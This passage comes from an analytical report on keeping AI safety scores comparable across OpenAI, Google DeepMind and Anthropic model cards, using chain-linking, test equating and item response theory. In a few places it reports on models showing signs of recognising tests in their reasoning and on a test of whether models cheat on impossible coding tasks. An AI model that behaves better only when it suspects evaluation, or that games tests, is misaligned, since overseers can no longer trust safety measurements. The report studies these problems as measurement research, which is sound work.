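OpenAI now tells readers not to compare cards directly, because "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time". The warning is sound, but a list of what changed in each category would be more useful. OpenAI already does something similar in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, where it dates each correction and records that it reran Astra on updated versions of several alignment tests.

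### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI has a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, for model abilities that could lead to severe harm. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

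OpenAI's reason was that it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. The revised framework also tracks only risks that meet a list of criteria, including that the harm is severe, measurable, and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion often works slowly, so it fits the last criterion poorly. Critics objected that persuasion can still be very dangerous for some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments.

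Rules and investigations can reduce misuse, but they do not measure whether each new model is more persuasive than the last. OpenAI could have stopped using persuasion to decide whether to release a model and still published the test results.

Removing the persuasion category would also have lowered GPT-4o's overall rating from medium risk to low. In 2024 OpenAI rated the model low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, and under its rules at the time the highest category rating determined the overall one.

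### The series up to GPT-6.2

In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI kept the Production Benchmarks but renamed the score from not_unsafe to "safe completion rate". The definition now covers a model's actions as well as its answers. If a model sent a threatening email and then wrote a harmless summary, a grader would have to check the action as well as the summary to catch the problem. The change should not affect conversations in which the model only writes text. OpenAI reported that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests.

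Two OpenAI system cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), keep a section on challenging prompts and add another new test, MentalHealthBench.

Newer models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the simulated coding tasks, signs of such recognition appeared in the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.56% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in 4.76% and GPT-6 Astra in 8.83%. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra but had similar results on most alignment tests. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean "we are losing ground", because tests become more misleading as models improve.

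If models behave better when they notice a test, a series of scores can drift even if the prompts, policy and grader stay the same. OpenAI partly checked for this by excluding every task on which any of the three models showed signs of recognising a test. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious cases than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% on the full set of tasks. But this check misses cases where a model notices a test without writing that down.

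The next table shows the categories in four cards, using one new model from each. For July and October 2025, the hate row lists non-violent hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment, in that order.

| Category | July 2025, ChatGPT agent | October 2025, GPT-5 update | May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant | August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.989 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.854 | 0.959 | 0.810 | 0.922 |
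| Nonviolent illicit | 0.826 | 0.800 | 0.957 | 0.997 |
| Violent illicit | 0.933 | 0.834 | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.926, 0.891, 0.803 | 0.853, 0.791, 0.706 | 0.827 (merged) | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.908 (intent), 0.947 (instructions) | 0.933 (intent), 0.890 (instructions) | 0.878 (one category) | 0.934 |
| Other sexual content | 0.891 ("illicit") | 0.910 ("exploitative") | 0.806 ("sexual") | 0.914 |
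| Personal data | 0.932 | 0.908 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Gore | Not listed | Not listed | 0.703 | 0.765 |
| Emotional reliance | Not listed | 0.976 | 0.963 (simulated users) | 0.961 (simulated users) |
| Mental health | Not listed | 0.926 | 0.999 (simulated users) | 0.981 (simulated users) |

The names in the first four rows have the longest unbroken run, from July 2025 to August 2026. Extremism and sexual content involving minors continue into the September appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But the prompts, grader or policy can change while a name stays the same, and the scores of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant show that at least one of the three probably changed between May and August.

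The longest run in a single table is much shorter. It covers five successive versions in the August card: GPT-5.3 Instant, the three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI publishes the scores themselves, while Google publishes only changes from the previous model, so readers can use the two models that appear in both the May and August tables to link them and extend the run back to GPT-5.1 Instant. The October 2025 and May 2026 tables have no model in common, so linking them would require results from the cards in between or running the October model on the current test.

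## Google and Anthropic: comparing each model with the one before

OpenAI's tables give the scores of several models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes only how far a new Gemini model's content-safety scores have moved from those of one named earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives these changes from Gemini 3 Pro:

| Automated test | Change | Direction |
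|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +0.10% | Worse |
| Safety in several languages | +0.11% | Worse |
| Safety of answers about images | −0.33% | Better |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02% | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08% | Better |

The changes are in percentage points, and the card gives neither model's own score. The last column is an inference, because the card shows the direction by colour and explains the sign only for tone. Google began printing "Lower is better" beside the safety and refusal scores in July 2026, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Applying that rule to the February figures makes sense, since Google labelled only the two increases "non-egregious". But Google also calls the figures changes "in performance" and describes the refusal test as measuring an ability, so a reader could easily take a plus sign for an improvement.

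On this reading, two of the three safety scores got slightly worse, although Google's summary was that the new model "outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro across both safety and tone".

### What readers can learn from a difference

The difference between two models' scores gives the direction of the change and its size in points. If the score is the share of answers that break a policy, the difference is also the lowest score the worse model could have had. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports a text safety change of −10.4 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have broken the policy in at least 10.4% of its answers on that test.

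A difference in percentage points does not give the relative change in failures. A fall of 10.4 points would remove every failure if the older model had failed 10.4% of the prompts, but only about a fifth of them if it had failed 50%. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly", by 5.4 points. That could mean more than six times as many failures if the rate rose from 1% to 6.4%, or about 14% more if it rose from 40% to 45.4%.

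A change of zero is even harder to interpret. Four Flash model cards in a row report no change in the safety of answers about images. In each pair, both models may have failed almost none of the prompts, which would mean the test is saturated, or both may have failed a third of them.

Google gives no margins of error or test sizes either. The McNemar test can show a significant difference only if the two models differ on at least six prompts, so the rise of 0.10 points in text safety for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be significant only in a set of about 6,000 prompts or more.

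Google expects some variation in these scores, so its staff review the answers that the automated tests flag. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reports that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This review is useful because more false positives don't mean that a model is less safe. But Google does not describe a similar check on the improvements, some of which could come from fewer false positives.

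Each score also covers all of Google's harm categories at once. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists six policies: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. If Google merged hate speech with harassment, or doubled the number of prompts about medical advice, readers couldn't tell from the table. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card doesn't include the list of policies, so readers have to follow references back through five earlier cards to find it.

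### How chain-linking works

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, but people stop buying some goods and start buying others. The economist Alfred Marshall proposed a solution in 1887, called chain-linking. Statisticians price one basket in two neighbouring periods and calculate the ratio of the two costs, which is called a link. They use a new basket for the next pair of periods, then multiply the links to measure how prices changed over the whole period.

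Suppose last year's basket rose from £100 to £104, a link of 1.04. This year's basket, which includes new goods, rose from £200 to £206, a link of 1.03. Multiplying the links gives a price rise of 7.1% over the two years (1.04 × 1.03 = 1.0712). The jump from £104 to £200 does not affect the result, because each link compares a basket's price only with the same basket's earlier price.

For AI safety tests, the prompts take the place of the basket. An invented company has four successive models, A to D, and replaces its test each time it releases one. It runs each new test on the new model and the one before:

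| Test | Earlier model's failure rate | Newer model's failure rate | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: 8% | B: 6% | 0.75 |
| Second | B: 15% | C: 12% | 0.80 |
| Third | C: 20% | D: 18% | 0.90 |

change from A to D = 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.54

By this calculation, failures fell by 46%, but a reader who compared A's published 8% with D's 18% would conclude that they had more than doubled.

If the company published only differences, it would report −2, −3 and −2 points. These add up to −7, which would put D's failure rate on the first test at 1%, whereas chaining the ratios gives 4.3% (8% × 0.54). A one-point drop is a different proportional change on a hard test than on an easy one, and a reader cannot calculate the ratios from the differences without the failure rates.

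Carrying the ratios over from one test to the next also requires assuming that a model that halves its failures on one set of prompts would roughly halve them on another.

### Chain drift

The result of a chain of comparisons can differ from that of a direct comparison between its first and last models, a problem called chain drift. One cause is that small errors build up. If each link has an independent random error of 10%, a chain of five links has an error of about 22% (10% × √5). Errors in the same direction build up faster. Building each test from the older model's failures favours the newer model, as can happen with OpenAI's challenging prompts. If this made failures look 5% lower at every link, five links would show a 23% fall in failures even if the models were equally safe (0.95⁵ = 0.77).

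Changing the mix of prompts can also cause drift, even if every measurement is exact. Suppose a company tests three models on hate and self-harm. Its first test is three-quarters hate prompts, and its second is three-quarters self-harm prompts.

| Model | Failure rate on hate | Failure rate on self-harm | Overall, first test | Overall, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 8% | Not run |
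| B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| C | 10% | 2% | Not run | 4% |

The first link is 0.5 (4% ÷ 8%) and the second is 1.0 (4% ÷ 4%), so the chain implies that failures halved between A and C. But A and C have the same failure rates in both categories. The chain is misleading because hate had much more weight in the first test, when B improved on it, than in the second, when that improvement was lost.

This kind of drift is worst when scores go down and then back up. In price indexes, it happens when shops cut prices for a sale and then restore them. The usual precautions are to chain less often and to check the chain against a direct comparison. An AI company that has kept its first model can make that check by running today's test on it. The check is harder for price statisticians, who cannot buy goods that are no longer sold.

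### Trying it on the Gemini cards

Google's larger Pro models and faster Flash models form separate chains of comparisons. The Flash chain starts with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which reports a text safety change of −3.1 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) report two of the later comparisons. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a minus sign is an improvement in every column.

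| New model | Compared with | Text | Several languages | Images | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro (November 2025) | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
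| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

For text safety, Google's cards give five consecutive comparisons in the Flash line, from 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and the changes add up to −7.6 points. If Google had used the same test throughout, 2.5 Flash would have failed at least 8.35% of it, because the changes up to 3.6 Flash add up to −8.35 points. The overall drop by 3.8 Flash would then be about 91% of failures if 2.5 Flash started at 8.35%, or 19% if it started at 40%. The cards don't rule out either starting rate.

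Unjustified refusals rose in each of the last four Flash model cards, by 3.0 percentage points in total, and Google described them as low every time. Each increase is small enough to dismiss, but together they would take a model from wrongly refusing 2% of borderline requests to wrongly refusing 5%. OpenAI's significance tests can also miss small changes that add up over several releases.

The figures for several languages fell by 5.45 points with 3.6 Flash and rose by 5.4 with 3.8 Flash, a pattern that makes drift likely. If the test stayed the same, 3.8 Flash lost almost all of the improvement made by 3.6 Flash. But if Google added prompts in new languages in the meantime, 3.8 Flash might be no worse than 3.5 Flash in the original languages, or it might be much worse.

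Google warns that it keeps refining its automated tests and updating its prompts, so the results are "not directly comparable with performance results found in previous Gemini model cards". The same sentence appears in all six cards in the table, so readers cannot tell which links used the same test. Chain-linking is meant for baskets that change, so a changed test would not by itself prevent it, but Google publishes neither the rates needed for ratios nor a description of what changed.

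The tone scores also have an unclear baseline. The column heading in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card's table names 3.7 Flash as the comparison model, but a footnote on tone names Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card has the same footnote. Tone improved by 5.3 points from 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash if the headings are right (8.9 − 3.31 − 0.47 + 0.2), but by only 0.2 if the footnote is right. The footnote is probably left over from an earlier card, because the Gemini 3.1 Pro card has a similar one that names 2.5 Pro.

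A chain of comparisons also works only if the model at the end of one link is the same as the model at the start of the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated June 2025, but the company's index, *Model cards*, lists an update in September. A card can be updated without a new version of the model, so a version number beside each comparison would show whether the model had changed.

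The Pro chain is shorter. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compares that family's safety with the 2.0 and 1.5 models, and two successive numerical comparisons connect 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. The index lists no other Pro model before Gemini 4 Argon, whose card dates from October 2026 and whose name places it in neither the Pro nor the Flash line. To continue the Pro chain, Google would have to compare Argon with 3.1 Pro. Comparing it with 3.8 Flash as well, on the same test, would join the two chains. So far, Google has compared models across the chains only in the Flash model cards published since May, using the results of manual attacks on the new models and on 3.1 Pro. It found "no egregious concerns" and gave no figures.

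### Severe risks: levels, but changing thresholds

Google does publish some scores for abilities that could lead to severe harm. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, it reports that the model scored 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored relative to human experts, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can calculate both the difference, 0.23, and the relative gain, 22%.

Google compares such results with "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. From November 2025 to August 2026, its cards reported that no Gemini model had reached a critical level. Two things changed during that period, so the series is less continuous than it looks.

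One change was to the taxonomy. In November and February, misalignment was a separate category, with two exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning". By August, Google had adopted a new version of its framework, combined misalignment with AI research and development, and added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested).

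The way Google reported situational awareness changed at the same time:

| Card | Result on situational awareness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Solved 3 of 11 challenges |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Almost 100% success on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently; inconsistent on others |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro |

All three results suggest increasing ability, but they do not form a series. The number of challenges solved is available only for the first model, and the third cannot be plotted on the same scale.

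The models also changed. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached it, after experts in attack tests obtained accurate and usable information. Google DeepMind still judged the model below the critical level, because the average results were modest and experts had to steer it to get some details. A reader who looked only at the final column, "CCL not reached", would miss the increase.

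Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters on misuse and loss of control, and assesses the model against tracked levels as well as critical ones. Google will have no results against the tracked levels from before the new framework unless it tests older models against them.

### A corrected score at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes numerical results in its system cards, and an error in one card can distort a comparison with the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May with incorrect results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks, which gives a model programming tasks that have no honest solution to see whether it cheats. Anthropic published the correct numbers on August 5, in the addendum for the next model, Claude Opus 4.1. It corrected the original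 card on September 2 and recorded the change in a dated log.

For four weeks, two Anthropic documents therefore gave different results for the same test, though the models had not changed. Suppose a card first gave a model's cheating rate as 30%, the correct rate was 45%, and the next model's rate was 40%. The new model's rate would be 10 points higher than the rate in the original card, but 5 points lower than the corrected rate in the newer card.

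Readers of the May card need the log to learn that a number in the card is wrong. The August addendum includes both the corrected result and the new one, so its readers can make the right comparison without knowing about the error.

An error of this kind would be harder for outsiders to spot in a chain of differences. If a company recorded a model's failure rate as 2 points too low, the model would look 2 points better than it should compared with its predecessor, and the next model would look 2 points worse than it should compared with it. These errors cancel when a reader adds the two differences, as long as the company used the same wrong score in both. If the company retested the model for the second comparison, as it must when the prompts change, the first error would stay in the running total permanently.

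### Reasons for publishing only differences

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives no reason for leaving out the rates, but some reasons are plausible. Safety tests often consist of unusually hard prompts, so a failure rate of 15% could alarm people whose own requests would almost never produce a harmful answer. Journalists might also rank companies by rates from unrelated tests. Publishing only differences also prevents readers from comparing scores from different cards, a mistake that readers of OpenAI's cards can make.

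The reasons for keeping the prompts secret, as MLCommons does with its official set, are stronger. But they do not apply to a failure rate, which reveals neither the prompts nor the answers.

Outside critics have objected to how little Google disclosed. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out after the model and lacked key results. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune, suggested that Google either "hadn't finished its safety testing" when it released the model or had decided to hold back results while the model was still a preview. Google wrote in November 2025 that its Gemini 3 Pro card included more essential information than earlier cards, but the additions did not extend to the safety rates.

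Google could keep most of the advantages of its format and still let readers build a chain. It would only have to publish both models' rates from the same run instead of only the difference, along with the number of prompts and any changes to the test. It already has both rates, because it needs them to calculate the difference. Once a year, it could also run the current test on the oldest model in the chain to measure how far the links had drifted.

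## Linking old and new tests through shared questions and shared models

School and admissions tests also have to keep scores comparable while their questions change. Universities compare applicants who took different versions of the SAT, a US admissions test, and those versions vary in difficulty. Examiners correct for this with a procedure called equating. Researchers now apply the statistical methods behind equating to AI benchmarks, including safety tests. Unlike chain-linking, these methods can put many tests and models on one scale at once.

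### How examiners keep one scale

The simplest approach is to give each version to a random half of the candidates. According to Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, the ACT and the SAT since its 2016 redesign use random groups. If one half averages 60 points on the old version and the other averages 55 on the new one, the new version is 5 points harder. When the spread of scores (the standard deviation) also differs, examiners can use this formula:

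equated score = old mean + (new score − new mean) × old spread ÷ new spread

With spreads of 10 and 8, a score of 63 on the new version becomes 70 (60 + 8 × 1.25).

If different groups take two versions of a test in different years, a lower average could mean harder questions or weaker candidates. To tell which, examiners include some of the same questions, called anchors, in both versions. If the groups do equally well on the anchors but one does worse on the rest, that group had the harder version. The SAT adopted this method in 1941 and still used it before its 2016 redesign.

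Moses lists six requirements, described as ideals, for treating scores from two versions of a test as interchangeable. Among them, both versions must measure the same thing under the same conditions, and the conversion must not depend on which group of people supplied the data. Many revisions of harm categories are meant to measure something different, so they don't meet the requirement to measure the same thing.

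PISA, the OECD's long-running international test of 15-year-olds, uses this method. The OECD gives shared questions the same difficulty values in every round. Trends are valid only if there are enough of these questions and their properties stay the same over time. From 2015 the OECD moved most of the test to computers and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end as wrong. It widened the margins of error on trends to allow for these changes, but did not re-estimate past results.

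### The item response model

Modern equating often uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(pass) is the probability that a test-taker passes a question, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, a, measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In a safety test, the test-taker is an AI model and a pass is a safe answer. If θ equals b, the model passes half the time. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty passes 73% of the time.

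Only the difference between ability θ and difficulty b matters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and separate analyses of an old and a new test will usually place it differently. Testers can use shared questions to measure the shift. If these questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, testers add 0.5 to results on the new scale. A model with an ability of 0.9 on the new scale therefore has 1.4 on the old one. If its predecessor had 1.1 on the old scale, the new model is better by 0.3, although it would appear worse by 0.2 without the adjustment.

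This shift depends on which questions the two tests share, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke call the resulting uncertainty linking error. If 25 shared questions give individual shifts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error on the average is about 0.16 (1.96 × 0.4 ÷ √25), so the improvement of 0.3 is larger than this margin. With only four shared questions, the margin would be 0.39, and testing more models would not reduce it.

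Shared test-takers can also link two tests. If a stored model has an ability of 1.4 on the old scale and 0.9 on the new one, the shift is again 0.5. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models, unlike people, do not get tired or learn from the first test, which makes them convenient anchors.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses shared models to link benchmarks of general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which treats each benchmark like a single question with its own difficulty and slope and uses the same formula to predict a model's score.

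In a simple case, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and a model scores 50% on the old one and 20% on the new one. Its odds of success are 1 on the old benchmark and 0.25 on the new one, so they are 4 times as high on the old one. A later model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 60%, so its odds there are 1.5. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 6 on the old benchmark, or an expected score of 86%.

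Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with three or fewer benchmark results, because a model can link only the benchmarks it was tested on.

The predictions were tested by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and estimating them from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so the predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. Errors partly cancel when a model has many scores, but a 10-point error on one test is larger than most changes between successive models in OpenAI's and Google's safety results.

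Some of the prediction errors arose because models were specialised. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If Claude models had been the only ones tested on both benchmarks, linking the benchmarks would have made GeoBench look too hard. Anchor models should therefore come from several developers.

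The long-term trend was more stable than individual predictions. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed, the median estimate was 0.54 and the range was 0.43 to 0.64. Changing the benchmark that fixes the zero point made little difference.

They also checked whether developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units (about a fifth of a year's progress) higher on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish than on others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detecting a change in the trend was harder. In simulations, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none.

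Epoch AI's index currently combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two, according to its *Methodology*. It recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed. Anyone comparing two years should take both values from the same edition.

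A safety version of the method would have a weakness: because it uses whole-benchmark scores, splitting one benchmark into two roughly doubles its weight. A company that split "illegal activity" into "drugs" and "weapons" would give the subject more influence without adding any prompts. Analysing individual questions avoids this.

The other weakness is that datasets may overlap too little. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes an internal version of the index at Anthropic, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index because too few results connect the two datasets.

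### Item response models on safety tests

Two papers from 2026 apply item response models to safety benchmarks. Both estimate the difficulty of individual prompts, which is needed to link an old version of a test to a revised one, but neither paper makes that link.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. A single safety scale explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across the benchmarks. Three scales explained 77%: refusal strictness, truthfulness, and what the researchers call contextual harm.

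Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests (a correlation of 0.89). But they tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore score higher on refusal tests by refusing more requests of all kinds.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built short tests from the most informative prompts. For refusal strictness, 25 chosen prompts gave a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random ones. For contextual harm, the chosen prompts were only slightly better (0.065 against 0.067). Short tests would make it easier to run the same anchors on every new model, but the researchers did not show that the same prompts will stay informative for future models.

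Estimates for individual prompts can also be unstable. When the researchers split the models in half, the 25 AdvBench prompts that seemed to discriminate best in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. A statistical correction for small samples raised this to 68%. Linking tests through only a few prompts that appear to discriminate well is therefore risky.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, studied six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. On a set of 1,000 attack prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The difference between scores of 0.957 and 0.999 is meaningful because it represents 43 failures versus 1. The best model's exact position is much less certain, because a second failure would have halved its measured odds of a safe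 answer.

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates apply to the models they tested and are not fixed properties of the prompts. Linking tests through shared prompts assumes that those prompts are equally hard for old and new models of the same ability, so testers need to check this each time they link tests.

### Linking two OpenAI system cards

OpenAI's system cards from May and August 2026 share two models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, enough for a rough link. The calculation uses log odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which have the same form as a(θ − b) in the item response model. For gore, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.867 in May and 0.812 in August, or 1.87 and 1.46 in log odds. Based on this model, adding the difference, 0.41, to August results converts them to the May scale. The table averages the two models' shifts to convert GPT-5.6 Sol's August score.

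| Category | Shift from GPT-5.3 Instant | Shift from GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Sol, May scale | GPT-5.1 Instant, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | +0.41 | +0.44 | 0.765 | 0.83 | 0.844 |
| Self-harm | +0.33 | +0.29 | 0.934 | 0.95 | 0.836 |
| Sexual | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.932 |
| Hate | Undefined | Undefined | 0.982 | None | 0.923 |

On gore, the published scores make GPT-5.6 Sol look 8 points worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. After linking, the gap is about 1 point. On sexual content, linking widens the gap from 2 points to 4.

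In the first three categories, the two anchors give similar shifts, which supports the method. But both anchors come from the same developer, the margin of error can't be calculated without the number of prompts, and part of each shift could come from updates to the older models.

### Perfect scores, new categories and separate scales

The link fails for hate because both anchors scored 1.000 in August, and the log odds of a perfect score are infinite. In item response theory, the information that one question provides about a model's ability is:

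information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the model's chance of passing a question. With a = 1, the information is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and 0.0099 at P = 0.99, so about 25 questions that a model passes 99% of the time provide as much information as one it passes half the time. At P = 1 the information is zero, so results from models that score 1.000 on OpenAI's older Standard set cannot link that set to another test.

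Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 0.999 so that the calculation still works, but that value is a convention. Using 0.99 instead would reduce the log odds from 6.9 to 4.6. Epoch AI also has a more useful rule, which is to include a model only if at least four of its scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. For a nearly saturated safety test, the best anchors are weaker models that still fail some prompts, even if nobody uses those models any more.

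Linking can't show how older models handled a harm category that the old test didn't measure. If the old test had no prompts on voice-cloning fraud, a past score could be calculated from other kinds of fraud only by assuming that models handled both equally well. PISA has a milder form of this problem. The OECD notes that changes in mathematics results between 2018 and 2022 partly reflect the new test's different emphasis. For AI tests, the solution is to run the new prompts on stored copies of old models, as OpenAI did for its mental health test.

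Different harms may also need different scales. If a model's ability rises from 0.5 to 1.0 on fraud and falls from 1.0 to 0.5 on self-harm, a single scale that weights them equally shows 0.75 both times. Testers can check for this by calculating the shift separately for each category. In the OpenAI example, the shifts for gore and sexual content have opposite signs, so one shift for the whole test would have been wrong for both. Linking each category separately fixes this but takes more anchors, so a test with 12 categories and 25 shared prompts in each would need 300.

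Prompts can also be easier for one developer's models than for others of the same overall ability. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) presents a way to select questions that behave alike across model families. The method selects questions using results from half of the developers and scores models from the other half, so a developer's own results cannot influence which questions its models are scored on. The paper uses the selected questions to check rankings, but testers could screen anchor questions the same way when linking old and new tests.

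### When shared questions leak

A shared question can end up in the training data of later models, making it easier for them than for earlier models. In the example with average difficulties of 0.2 and −0.3, this leakage might lower the second average to −0.6. Testers would then add 0.8 instead of 0.5, and every new model would look 0.3 units safer than it is.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a check in which testers give each model the original question and a paraphrase that requires the same skill. A model that has memorised the original does better on it than on the paraphrase, while a model that has only the skill does equally well on both. According to the paper's title, contamination rarely changes how models rank, but a trend is still wrong if later scores are inflated.

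Testers can drop the questions that fail this check, as long as enough others remain. They can also keep the anchors secret, as MLCommons does with its official prompts. Shared models offer better protection, because a model that finished training in 2024 cannot have learned prompts written in 2026.

### Keeping old models as anchors

An old model can serve as an anchor only if testers can still run it unchanged. Many models are available only through their developers' servers, and the developers can update or withdraw them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay graders, found that moving to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. The researchers also lost access to one version partway through the study. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts they tested. The same precaution would suit AI graders in safety tests.

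Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a similar check on models themselves. They stored each model's answers to 500 prompts, collected new answers from 16 hosted services, and looked for the closest match. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. This comparison can show that a service still behaves like the original model but cannot prove the underlying model is the same.

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can keep a copy permanently. Testers still have to record the software and settings, which can affect the answers. They will also have to add newer models over time, because an old model that fails every prompt on a harder test provides as little information as one that passes them all. Each new anchor should take at least one test that the older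 anchors also take.

Running a closed model requires its developer's cooperation. Both fixed points of Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are closed. Their recorded scores will keep the existing scale in place, but the models can help link future benchmarks only if someone can still run them.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* quotes the period as "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The promise does not give outsiders access. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies", and says it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

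Anthropic says it retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex. Running a few thousand test prompts on a stored model once a year would cost far less. Anthropic could therefore run each new safety test on retired models, such as Claude Opus 3 (retired January 5, 2026), and publish the scores beside those of its current models.

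## A procedure for revising harm categories in AI safety reports

An AI company or benchmark maker could carry most of its safety figures across a revision by following nine steps, in this order:

1. Keep every prompt, every answer and every version of the policy and the grader. Keep the tested models as well. The later steps depend on this one.
2. Label answers more finely than the published categories. If reviewers record "threat", "slur" or "insult to a public figure", the company can regroup the labels later without rereading anything.
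3. Publish a crosswalk that shows where the cases in each old category go.
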